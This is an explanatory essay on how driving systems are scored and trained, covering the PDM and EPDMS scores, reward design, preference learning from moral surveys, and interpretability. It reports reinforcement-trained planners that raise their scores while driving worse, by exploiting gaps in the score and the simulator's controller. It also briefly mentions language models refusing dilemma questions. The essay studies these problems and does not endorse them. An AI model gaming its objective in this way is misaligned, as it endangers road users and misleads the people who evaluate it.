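A car that stops for everyone waiting at a marked crossing loses a few seconds each time. Whether training produces such a car depends on how the objective weighs those seconds against the pedestrians' safety. The objective sets this trade-off even if the engineers never discussed it, because a formula that scores driving with a single number has to rank slower, safer trajectories against faster, riskier ones.

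Imitation learning minimises the squared distance from the recorded path, so it penalises a one-metre error equally whether the car moves towards an empty kerb or towards a child. Engineers can change this by giving errors towards the child more weight.

Suppose half the recorded drivers left a child one metre of space and the other half left two. If all errors count equally, the squared error is smallest at the average, 1.5 metres. If errors towards the child count nine times as much, it is smallest at 1.9 metres. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the extra 40 centimetres come entirely from the weighting somebody chose.

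### What a close pass scores

Distance from a recording is poor evidence of safety, so researchers have designed scores for the driving itself. The PDM score comes from the benchmark paper *NAVSIM* (2024) and takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose among its own proposals. The model under test receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, and it computes:

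PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The extended version, EPDMS, adds four terms. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision (0 for hitting a road user, ½ for a static object) | 0, ½ or 1 |
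| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Driving in the direction of traffic | 0, ½ or 1 |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | No imminent collision if the car held its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
| C, HC | Comfort: acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) within limits | 0 or 1 |
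| LK | Keeping near the centre of the lane | 0 or 1 |
| EC | Consistent acceleration and jerk from one plan to the next | 0 or 1 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers often report them out of 100. Researchers also use them to train driving systems. *FlowR2A* (2026), for instance, uses the PDM score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the trained system.

Suppose a car doing 50 km/h comes up behind a cyclist. It can hold its speed and pass her with a gap of half a metre, covering 56 metres in four seconds. Or it can slow down and leave 1.5 metres, covering 39 metres in the same time, 70 per cent as far. Assume that the reference planner would also cover 56 metres, and that both plans avoid a collision and are smooth enough to count as comfortable. The fast plan also passes the time-to-collision test, because the car's path runs parallel to the cyclist's and would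 never touch her. The slower plan's PDM score is (5 × 0.7 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.875.

| Plan | PDM score | EPDMS (first stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, gap of 0.5 m | 100 | 100 |
| Slower, gap of 1.5 m | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Slower, gap of 1.5 m, too long off the lane's centre | 87.5 | 78.1 |

The close pass does better on both scores. EPDMS can also penalise the wider pass if the car has to move off the centre of its lane to leave the extra metre. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the lane-keeping term penalises driving too far from the centre line for an extended time, except at junctions.

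Cao and colleagues soften such effects with a filter that ignores any violation the recorded driver also committed. This avoids penalising the model for wrong labels or for sensible manoeuvres, such as using the opposite lane to go round an obstacle. The model can then move over for the cyclist without penalty if the recorded driver did, but it can also run a red light without penalty if the recorded driver ran it.

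The PDM score penalises some dangerous passes. If the car's path points at the cyclist and the time to collision falls below the threshold, the score drops to 7/12, or 58.3%, and the slower plan scores higher. The score does not account for the danger of passing parallel to the cyclist with a narrow gap, partly because the cyclist repeats her recorded movements and so cannot wobble when a car passes half a metre away.

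These scores imply a trade-off between the cyclist's safety and a faster pass. Suppose that the close pass sometimes ends in a collision, which scores 0, and the slower one never does. A planner that maximises its average score would still pass close unless it hit more than one cyclist in eight. At realistic risks, the scores justify very little caution. In the invented example of a car between a cyclist and a lorry, the car hit the cyclist in 40 of a million overtakings when it left her one metre. Under the PDM score, removing that risk entirely would justify giving up about half a centimetre of the 56 metres.

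NAVSIM took its weights from the Predictive Driver Model and a 2023 planning competition, and did not choose them for use on the road. It reports that the top three entries in its own competition kept their places when all the terms counted equally. This supports using the score to rank models, but even with equal weights the close pass scores 100 and the slower one 90.

### Who gets hit, and how hard

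Any at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the PDM score to zero, while hitting a static object halves it. The score therefore ranks people above property, much like rule 7 of the German commission, and makes no distinction by age or gender, in line with rule 9. But denting another car results in the same zero as killing a child. If every available trajectory ends in a collision with a road user, they all score zero, so braking to 10 km/h before the impact does not improve a model's score.

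The PDM score also does not depend on who bears the risk. When the car passed between the cyclist and the lorry, a gap of 1.5 metres to the cyclist led to the fewest collisions, with 40 per million overtakings against 50 at 1.0 metre and 52 at 1.8. If progress is the same, the score is therefore highest at 1.5 metres. Both engineers in that example chose 1.8 metres once the passenger had a better airbag, but the score is still highest at 1.5 because its formula includes collisions but not injuries.

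The NAVSIM score does not penalize a car for being hit from behind, because the benchmark does not class these collisions as the car's fault. *NAVSIM* lists this among its limitations. Training on the score therefore does almost nothing to teach a model to consider a motorcyclist behind it when it brakes.

### Rewards that pay more for crashing than for staying parked

The PDM score at least gives no points for a drive that ends with the car hitting somebody. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that many earlier rewards did worse. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, with details from the researchers who wrote them. They applied eight checks, which also work for the cost functions of hand-written planners.

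| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward steer behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | Does a clearly worse drive earn more? | 7 of 9 rewards pay more for a crash than for staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before staying parked earns more? | All 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
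| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour by the trained model earn extra reward? | One example, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; collisions and repair costs can overlap |
| Trial and error | Did the researchers adjust the reward until the model drove well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose researchers described the process |
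| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out parts of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means giving points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in lane. One of the reviewed rewards subtracts points for every lane change, which would discourage a car from changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The lane-keeping term in EPDMS can have the same effect.

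Knox and colleagues checked the order of preference by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Under the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, they calculated 501 points for the crash and none for staying parked. The car earns a point for every metre, while the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points. A completed trip of one kilometre earns 1,003 points, so the reward still favours arriving safely if the car can. But the crash scores lower than the completed trip mainly because the car misses the second half, and a crash just before the destination would lose only a few points.

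The check on risk tolerance finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. If p is the share of trips that succeed and G is the total reward for a trip, that point lies where

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions gives the car 1 point for getting across, takes 10 for a collision and takes 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the totals at 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time runs out:

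p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving therefore earns more reward than waiting once the car completes about five crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more even if the car crashes every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a total of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that produces the published result.) Knox and colleagues estimate that this break-even rate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who would therefore crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. Isele and colleagues would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 to hold the car at the junction to even that standard.

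Designers may set such low penalties deliberately, because a model that loses heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can begin with a model that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. In their own analysis, they had to estimate trip lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. These uncertainties could change a result by a factor of two or ten, but hardly by 2,000.

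All these rewards come from research published by 2020, and nobody outside Waymo or Tesla knows what rewards the two companies use now. Waymo trains with rewards, and it could not have its injury record if its cars crashed every kilometre. Either its reward is far stricter than the published ones, or other parts of the system, such as the validation layer, compensate for a lenient reward.

### Models that exploit their scores

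Gaps in a score matter more in reinforcement learning than in benchmark rankings, because training searches for whatever raises the score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested for such a gap in the PDM score, which has no term for driving direction. They shifted planned trajectories sideways into lanes with oncoming traffic and kept the speed the same. This gave them 42 matched pairs in which the right-way and wrong-way plans agreed almost exactly on everything the score measures. The wrong-way plans covered 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, and their scores differed from those of the right-way plans by 0.002 points out of 100.

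Zhu and colleagues also compared five planners trained by imitation with versions trained further, or rebuilt, with reinforcement learning. The PDM score rose for all five, but lane keeping got worse in four. The smaller version of ReCogDrive improved its PDM score from 86.3 to 90.5, while its lane-keeping score fell from 86.0 to 80.2 and its driving-direction score fell from 98.0 to 96.7. Its EPDMS, which includes both of those measures, still rose by 1.9 points, so part of the improvement was real.

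The fifth planner, NoRD, also improved on lane keeping and direction. It started from a PDM score of only 73.8, and Zhu and colleagues think it had more room to improve. Training on an incomplete score does not necessarily harm the aspects of driving that the score omits, but harm seems more likely once a model already drives well and has no easy improvements left to make.

A model can also exploit the way the simulator carries out its plans. The PDM score is based on the car's movement after a controller has smoothed the plan. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's average peak planned acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. A car with a different controller might follow the jerky plan more closely. In closed-loop tests, Zhu and colleagues found that gains from training could turn into losses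 when they changed how the simulated car carried out the plans.

Scores based on human judgement have loopholes too. A benchmark built on Waymo's driving data compares a model's plan with up to three trajectories that human raters have graded. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a model could swerve towards a cyclist at four seconds and return in time for the next check. The score also counts only the best match among the graded trajectories, so a model could aim for whichever is easiest to copy. To close these loopholes in training, the researchers checked the plan every second and combined the raters' trajectories with fixed weights. They did this as a precaution, not because they had caught a model using the loopholes.

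None of this research involved cars on public roads. Zhu and colleagues measured lane keeping, direction and smoothness, so their results show that driving can get worse while the score rises, but not how many people would be hurt.

### A wrong objective or a failure to learn it

A driving model can behave badly because its objective is flawed or because it has failed to learn a good one. *Deep Learning and Ethics* (LaCroix and Prince, 2023) calls these the outer and inner alignment problems. A model that drives against the traffic because direction doesn't affect its score has an outer alignment problem. The paper's example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may end up with many draws instead of wins. The inner problem can arise when training stops short of the best solution or when the training data are unrepresentative.

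Engineers can often distinguish a wrong objective from a network's failure to learn a correct one by scoring the bad drive and a corrected version of it, a comparison Knox and colleagues suggest for finding loopholes. If the bad drive scores higher, the objective is wrong, as with the close pass, which scored 100 against 87.5 for the corrected version. If a car hits a cyclist it failed to detect at dusk, the drive scores 0 and a corrected one would score far more, so the objective was right and the network had not learned to meet it. The network that brakes only when its own brake light is on is another such case, because its recordings did not represent what happens when it drives by itself.

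The two faults need different fixes. More images of cyclists at dusk may help a network that fails to detect them, but more training on the PDM score would only make the network repeat the close pass more consistently.

This test works only if people agree on which drive is better. LaCroix and Prince follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating the technical question of how to build values into a model from the normative question of which values are right. The two engineers' disagreement about the cyclist and the lorry is normative. One would accept minimising total risk as the correct objective, the other would reject it, and no measurement of the trained car can show who is right.

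### Putting a number on the trade-off

Driving at any useful speed puts other people at some risk, so every driver trades some safety for progress. Rewarding progress is therefore not in itself a flaw in a training objective. The close pass is a problem because it puts the cyclist at far too much risk for the progress gained, and because nobody chose that trade-off with cyclists in mind.

Knox and colleagues suggest making this trade-off openly by expressing every outcome in money. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of 11.6 million dollars per statistical life in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour (an assumption for this example), waiting 20 seconds behind a cyclist costs 11 cents, as much as a risk of death of about one in 100 million. On these figures, the car should wait if overtaking at once would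 add more risk than that. The PDM score's one-in-eight figure was for collisions, most of which are not fatal. But even if only one in 1,000 were, a car following the score would still take a far greater risk of causing a death to save about a second.

People can dispute an explicit figure. A cyclists' association could argue that 11.6 million dollars is too low, and a regulator could test whether the car waits as often as the figure implies. Engineers could also see what a change would do. Suppose they add a term to the PDM score that equals 1 for a gap of 1.5 metres and 0 for half a metre. The slower plan then scores higher than the close pass once the term's weight exceeds 1.5; the weight for progress is 5. *RAPiD* (2026) makes a similar change by training with a version of the PDM score that adds penalties for speeding and for getting too close to road users ahead.

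Pricing outcomes in money would not settle how to share risk, though, because adding up everyone's costs again favours the lowest total over the cyclist's claim. Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

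*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the right weights also depend on the region, the weather and the surroundings. This supports Elluswamy's complaint that no single number for a puddle or an oncoming lane fits every scene. Some researchers therefore learn the reward from people's choices, while others program the planner with rules for sharing risk.

An end-to-end car would not necessarily drive by the published figure, because the figure would guide only its training.

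## Learning moral choices from human judgements

People disagree about how much a cyclist's risk should count against a passenger's time, so some researchers ask people to choose between outcomes instead of trying to find the correct weight. A program can then fit a voting rule or a reward function to the answers. How much this helps depends on whom the researchers ask, what they ask, and how the fitting handles disagreement among the answers.

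### Surveys of whom a car should save

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) report six studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers at all costs. In one study, participants rated the most moral way to program a car from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median rating was 85 in the paper's 2015 preprint.

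Participants also disapproved of a law that would require such sacrifices, and said they would be less willing to buy a car under it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. This reasoning is sound if the law would deter buyers, because the law would matter only in rare collisions, whereas a delay affects every crash the cars would have prevented. But what people said in 2015 about cars they could not yet buy is weak evidence of what they would actually buy.

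The studies also show that the same people favour one car when asked what is moral and another when asked what they would buy. The behaviour of a car trained on human judgements therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

The Moral Machine put similar questions to far more people. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a car about to crash and two groups of one to five characters, and the participant decided which group would die. The program varied nine factors, including the characters' age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

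For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often participants spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age the difference was 0.49, so participants spared the younger group about three times in four. The other very strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Participants had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

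Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their participants' answers. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its preference for sparing the young is much weaker. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its participants showed stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and high-status characters, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. A single worldwide average would hide these differences.

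The preference for the young conflicts with rule 9 of the German commission, which forbids distinctions by age, and with the German law that followed. A car that copied the survey's preferences would be illegal in Germany. Awad and colleagues say that governments which refuse children special status must be ready to explain why, because people will be furious when a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that policymakers should give in to the public.

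Clicking on a picture is also quite different from driving. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in a virtual reality driver's seat and had them choose between two lanes with different obstacles. Participants generally spared the greater number, and the other variables had limited influence. This supports the survey's finding about numbers of lives more than its finer rankings of who deserves to live.

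### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a procedure that could choose for a car. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The procedure describes every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs are in a group and whether they are crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight each voter gives to each number:

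P(voter i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here x and z are the two outcomes, and βᵢ is the list of voter i's weights. The dot product multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds up the results. The function Φ, taken from the normal distribution, turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50 per cent and a total of 1 becomes 84 per cent.

A car has no time to run 1.3 million voter models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weights in advance. The car then uses the average weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers prove that, when the average model replaces the individual voters' models, the same outcome would win under many common voting rules.

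Averaging weights, however, can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose that two voters favour outcome A by 1 point each and a third favours B by 2.5. The average favours B by 0.17 points, because the third voter's stronger preference outweighs the other two. But the voters' probabilities of choosing A are 84, 84 and 0.6 per cent, so A would receive 56 per cent of the vote.

Such reversals are rare in the real data. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures don't measure whether the choice is morally right or whether the individual models represent the voters accurately. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, 30 comparisons per voter identified the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time. The real voters each gave about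 half as many answers, from which the procedure had to estimate 23 weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote only for cases that neither better driving nor the law can settle. Even then, the car needs a list of possible outcomes and the people affected by each, which an end-to-end network doesn't have to produce. The survey's scenarios, like other trolley cases, also treat every outcome as certain.

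### Why the survey can't settle the matter

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that participants may have been poorly informed or answered in haste, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average. Adding voters reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. It may be better to ask fewer people and give them more time. Some of the same researchers applied the method to food donations in Pittsburgh, with a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff as voters, and found these voters exceptionally thoughtful. A similar panel for cars could include cyclists, drivers and people who treat crash injuries.

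The sample is also self-selected. Awad and colleagues say that it probably resembles the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars, and they advise policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They also point out that the answers follow known cultural and economic differences between countries. This makes the answers unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't make their average representative. The number of respondents per country in the country analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125, so counting every respondent equally would give the country with the most respondents more than 4,400 times the weight of the country with the fewest.

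Even a perfectly representative sample could give morally wrong answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using the survey as a benchmark treats its data as a proxy for moral facts. Awad and colleagues found that participants in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters, and they suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. A car trained on those answers would reproduce an existing injustice by favouring high-status people when deciding whom to save.

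Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers haven't agreed on the right principles either, so what society agrees on is the best approximation available. Social agreement is a reasonable way to choose among defensible answers, such as the two engineers' positions for a car between a cyclist and a lorry, but a poor way to decide which answers are defensible.

### How a preference model learns

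A preference model turns people's choices between pairs of outcomes into a reward for training. The usual method goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model gives each outcome a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that 100 people watch two clips of a car overtaking a cyclist. In clip A it leaves 1.5 metres, in clip B half a metre, and 80 people prefer A. Before training, both clips have the same score, so the formula predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the choice each person made. This average falls from 0.69 to its minimum of 0.50 when

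r(A) − r(B) = ln(80 / 20) = 1.39

and the predicted chance of choosing A is then 80 per cent. Reinforcement learning can now use r as its reward. If nothing else differs, a car that maximises r will always leave 1.5 metres, not four times in five, so the minority's view has no effect on how it drives. This is harmless when the minority likes close passes, but less so when the minority is the group at risk.

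The scores also measure how widely people agree on a choice, not how much it matters. If 99 of 100 people prefer a smooth stop to a jerky one, the scores differ by ln(99 / 1) = 4.60, more than three times the difference for the cyclist's extra metre. A car that added up these scores would pass the cyclist a metre closer to avoid a jerky stop. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about kidney transplants. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. Developers can reduce the problem by having people compare a close pass and a smooth stop directly with a wide pass and a jerky one.

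Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If every rater chooses A, the formula has no best score difference, because a larger one always fits the answers slightly better. Training then pushes the scores apart until something else stops it, even though unanimity among very few raters may be a coincidence.

### What the Ethical Decision Head learned

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used a preference model of this kind to train a small network for emergencies in which braking can't prevent a collision. The network receives 40 numbers that describe the situation, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each possible path, and outputs a decision to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario describes a single decision and includes no camera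 images or simulated driving.

Two raters from a college population, neither formally trained in the ethical theories involved, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one in each pair. In the reward, the preference model's score was weighted at 70 per cent and basic safety rules at 30 per cent. The researchers then checked the network's decisions against a rulebook, whose utilitarian rule defines the correct action as the one with the fewest casualties.

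The network trained on the raters' preferences chose the correct action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the preference model and trained directly on a hand-written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network had learned ethics as people practise it. They also cite omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by not acting.

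The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve, and it is not a possible score on 40 scenarios worth 2.5 points each. A fairer comparison is with the training curve for the raters' preferences, which levels off near 50 per cent. The difference is still large, so the preference model probably caused the failure, but that does not show that the model had learned the raters' ethics.

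The distribution of correct answers suggests another explanation. The rulebook requires keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40, but the network trained on preferences never swerved left.

| Way of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always swerve right | 20% |
| Always keep course | 30% |
| Choose at random | 33% |
| Network trained on preferences (test scenarios) | 42.5% |
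| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Perfect, except for never swerving left | 50% |

If half the test scenarios called for a left swerve, as in the full set, the network handled 17 of the other 20 correctly. It had apparently learned most of the task but not the left swerve. Omission bias can't easily explain this, because a network that had learned to avoid swerving would also avoid swerving right, and swerving left is no worse morally than swerving right. Mbrice and colleagues report that the network chose self-sacrifice over saving the most people in about half the scenarios, the same share in which it should have swerved left.

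The meaning of self-sacrifice here is unclear. Mbrice and colleagues describe the utilitarian aim as minimising total casualties, but say that the labels mark the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. If only pedestrians count, the rulebook leaves out passenger deaths and would often recommend sacrificing the passengers.

A plausible alternative cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples instead of a general pattern. Using two raters provides little protection against it. Mbrice and colleagues had reduced how often they updated the preference model to limit overfitting. In a figure caption, they attribute the divergence between the learned reward and the true one to overfitting to noise in the preferences, but their discussion denies that the behaviour results from model failure. They don't report how often the raters chose self-sacrifice, which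 would be the most direct evidence for their reading.

Larger studies also make it unlikely that these two raters represent people in general. Participants in the Moral Machine and in Faulhaber and colleagues' driving simulator mostly spared the greater number of people. Those in Bonnefon and colleagues' studies approved of sacrificing passengers only when it saved more lives, and preferred to ride in cars that wouldn't sacrifice them. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding applies only to these two raters, but they also draw a much broader conclusion about human ethics.

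A Kantian version of the experiment doesn't help decide between the explanations. Its rulebook prescribes keeping course in all 200 scenarios, so a network that ignored its input would get every one right. Mbrice and colleagues accept this and use the result only as a check that training was stable, but even a network with scrambled inputs would pass that check.

A more informative test would be to swap left and right in every scenario and in the raters' choices, then retrain the network. If the network then never swerved right, the cause would be something in the scenarios or the raters' choices. If it still never swerved left, the cause would be the training process.

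### Language models on the same dilemmas

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, so they might reproduce human moral preferences without any raters. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. He measured each one's preferences on the nine factors and calculated the distance D from the human average. The distance shrinks slowly as the model's size S grows:

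D ∝ S^−0.10

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to the human average, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones. Size explains only about half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to use published estimates for the sizes of commercial models.

Being closer to the average human judgement doesn't make a model more ethical. Takemoto notes that the human data come mostly from Western countries and do not represent a universal moral standard. A model that matched the average exactly would reproduce the participants' preference for executives over homeless people.

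In early tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which also used dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, language models frequently refused to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms. A driving system can't avoid such a dilemma by refusing, because a car whose brakes have failed will hit somebody even if its software makes no choice. Neither study tested whether a model's answers match how it would drive.

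### Preferences about ordinary driving

Most preference training for cars teaches a model to prefer safe trajectories to unsafe ones in ordinary traffic, not to resolve dilemmas, and the preferences often come from a formula instead of people. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language-action model in this way. Its program marks a recorded trajectory as unsafe if the time to collision falls below a threshold. It then generates alternatives, picks the one with the highest PDM score as the safe counterpart, and trains the model to move towards the safe trajectory and away from the unsafe one.

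The model scored 89.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, 1.3 per cent better than a version trained without unsafe examples. On DeepAccident, another benchmark, its collision rate was 3.36 per cent. This is useful progress on avoiding crashes, but the time-to-collision test, like the PDM score, can overlook a close pass of a cyclist, so the program could mark such a pass as safe. When it does mark a trajectory as unsafe, all the alternatives follow the centre of the lane and differ only in speed, so the model can learn to slow down behind the cyclist but not to move over and give her more room.

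SpanVLA, another driving model, relies more on human judgement. According to Tian and colleagues, it learns from real moments when a person took over from the software. Takeovers are better evidence than survey clicks in one respect, because the person is reacting to real traffic. But they record the judgement of someone inside the car. A passenger who is comfortable passing close to a cyclist won't take over, and the cyclist has no way to intervene.

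## Why a driving decision is hard to trace inside the network

The small network in *The Ethical Decision Head* had 40 inputs and three possible outputs, yet the evidence doesn't settle why it never swerved left. Explaining a decision is much harder for an end-to-end driving system, which works from camera images and has millions of weights or more. Part of the difficulty is that companies keep their systems secret, but some would remain even if they published everything, because nobody can find the reason for a decision just by reading the weights.

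### Secrecy and unintelligibility

Tesla hasn't published its reward function, and Waymo hasn't said whether its validation layer has its own perception system. The law can address this kind of secrecy, because a regulator or a court could order both companies to disclose the information.

Disclosing a network doesn't make it intelligible. PlanT 2.0, a research planner with 41.4 million weights, is open source (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, *Attention Is Not Relevance*, 2026). An engineer who has the weights and a recorded scene can recompute the planned path step by step. But the steps are multiplications and additions, without labels such as "pedestrian" or "hurry". Héder calls this opacity from a human point of view, which persists even though software is "knowable down to the last bit" (*The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, 2020).

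Héder adds that even designers who fully understood the software couldn't predict everything the car does. A computer slows down when it overheats, so it may finish fewer calculations in the time available and classify the same object less reliably than on a cool day. He concludes that designers can't simply program a car with a utilitarian or any other morality. His examples don't quite support that, because designers can require a minimum number of calculations in any weather. Heat affects modular cars just as much. Unintelligible weights are a bigger problem in an end-to-end car, where every step from image to trajectory depends on them.

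### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron in such a network is a single number, which the network computes by multiplying the outputs of earlier neurons by weights and adding the results. Many designs then replace negative totals with zero. If each neuron stood for one thing, an inspector could check whether the neuron for "person at the kerb" was active before a collision.

Real neurons seldom respond to only one kind of thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting something these have in common and found that it wasn't. Such neurons make connections hard to follow, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links. Language models have the same problem. According to *Superposition is not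 just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

Networks mix meanings in this way because they have more features to represent than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks trained on artificial data. When all the features were present most of the time, a network with room for two kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rare, the network represented more features than it had neurons, though the features then interfered with each other somewhat.

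An invented example with two neurons and three features shows how the packing works. Each feature produces its own pair of neuron values, v, and a later part of the network reads feature j from the current pair a with a dot product:

reading of feature j = max(0, a · vⱼ)

| In the scene | Neuron A | Neuron B | Pedestrian reading | Brake-light reading | Cyclist reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
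| Brake lights | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and brake lights | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two neurons represent three features perfectly as long as only one feature is present. But an inspector who sees only that neuron A is at −0.50 can't tell whether the scene contains brake lights or a cyclist. When a pedestrian and brake lights appear together, the network's output for each is half strength. Training leaves such errors uncorrected if the combination is rare. Emergencies often combine several rare things, so this interference between features might be worst where it matters most, but these toy networks can't show whether that happens in driving.

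### Maps of pixels and objects

Many researchers leave individual neurons aside and ask which parts of the image affected the output. A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated importance. The simplest kind uses the gradient

Eᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

where S is the output, such as the planned braking, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If Eᵢ is large, a small change to that pixel would change the braking a lot.

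Some of these maps reveal very little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Guided Backpropagation produced the same picture throughout. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and involves no learning. Plain gradients and another popular method, Grad-CAM, passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had lost their learned weights, but the map no longer agreed with the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

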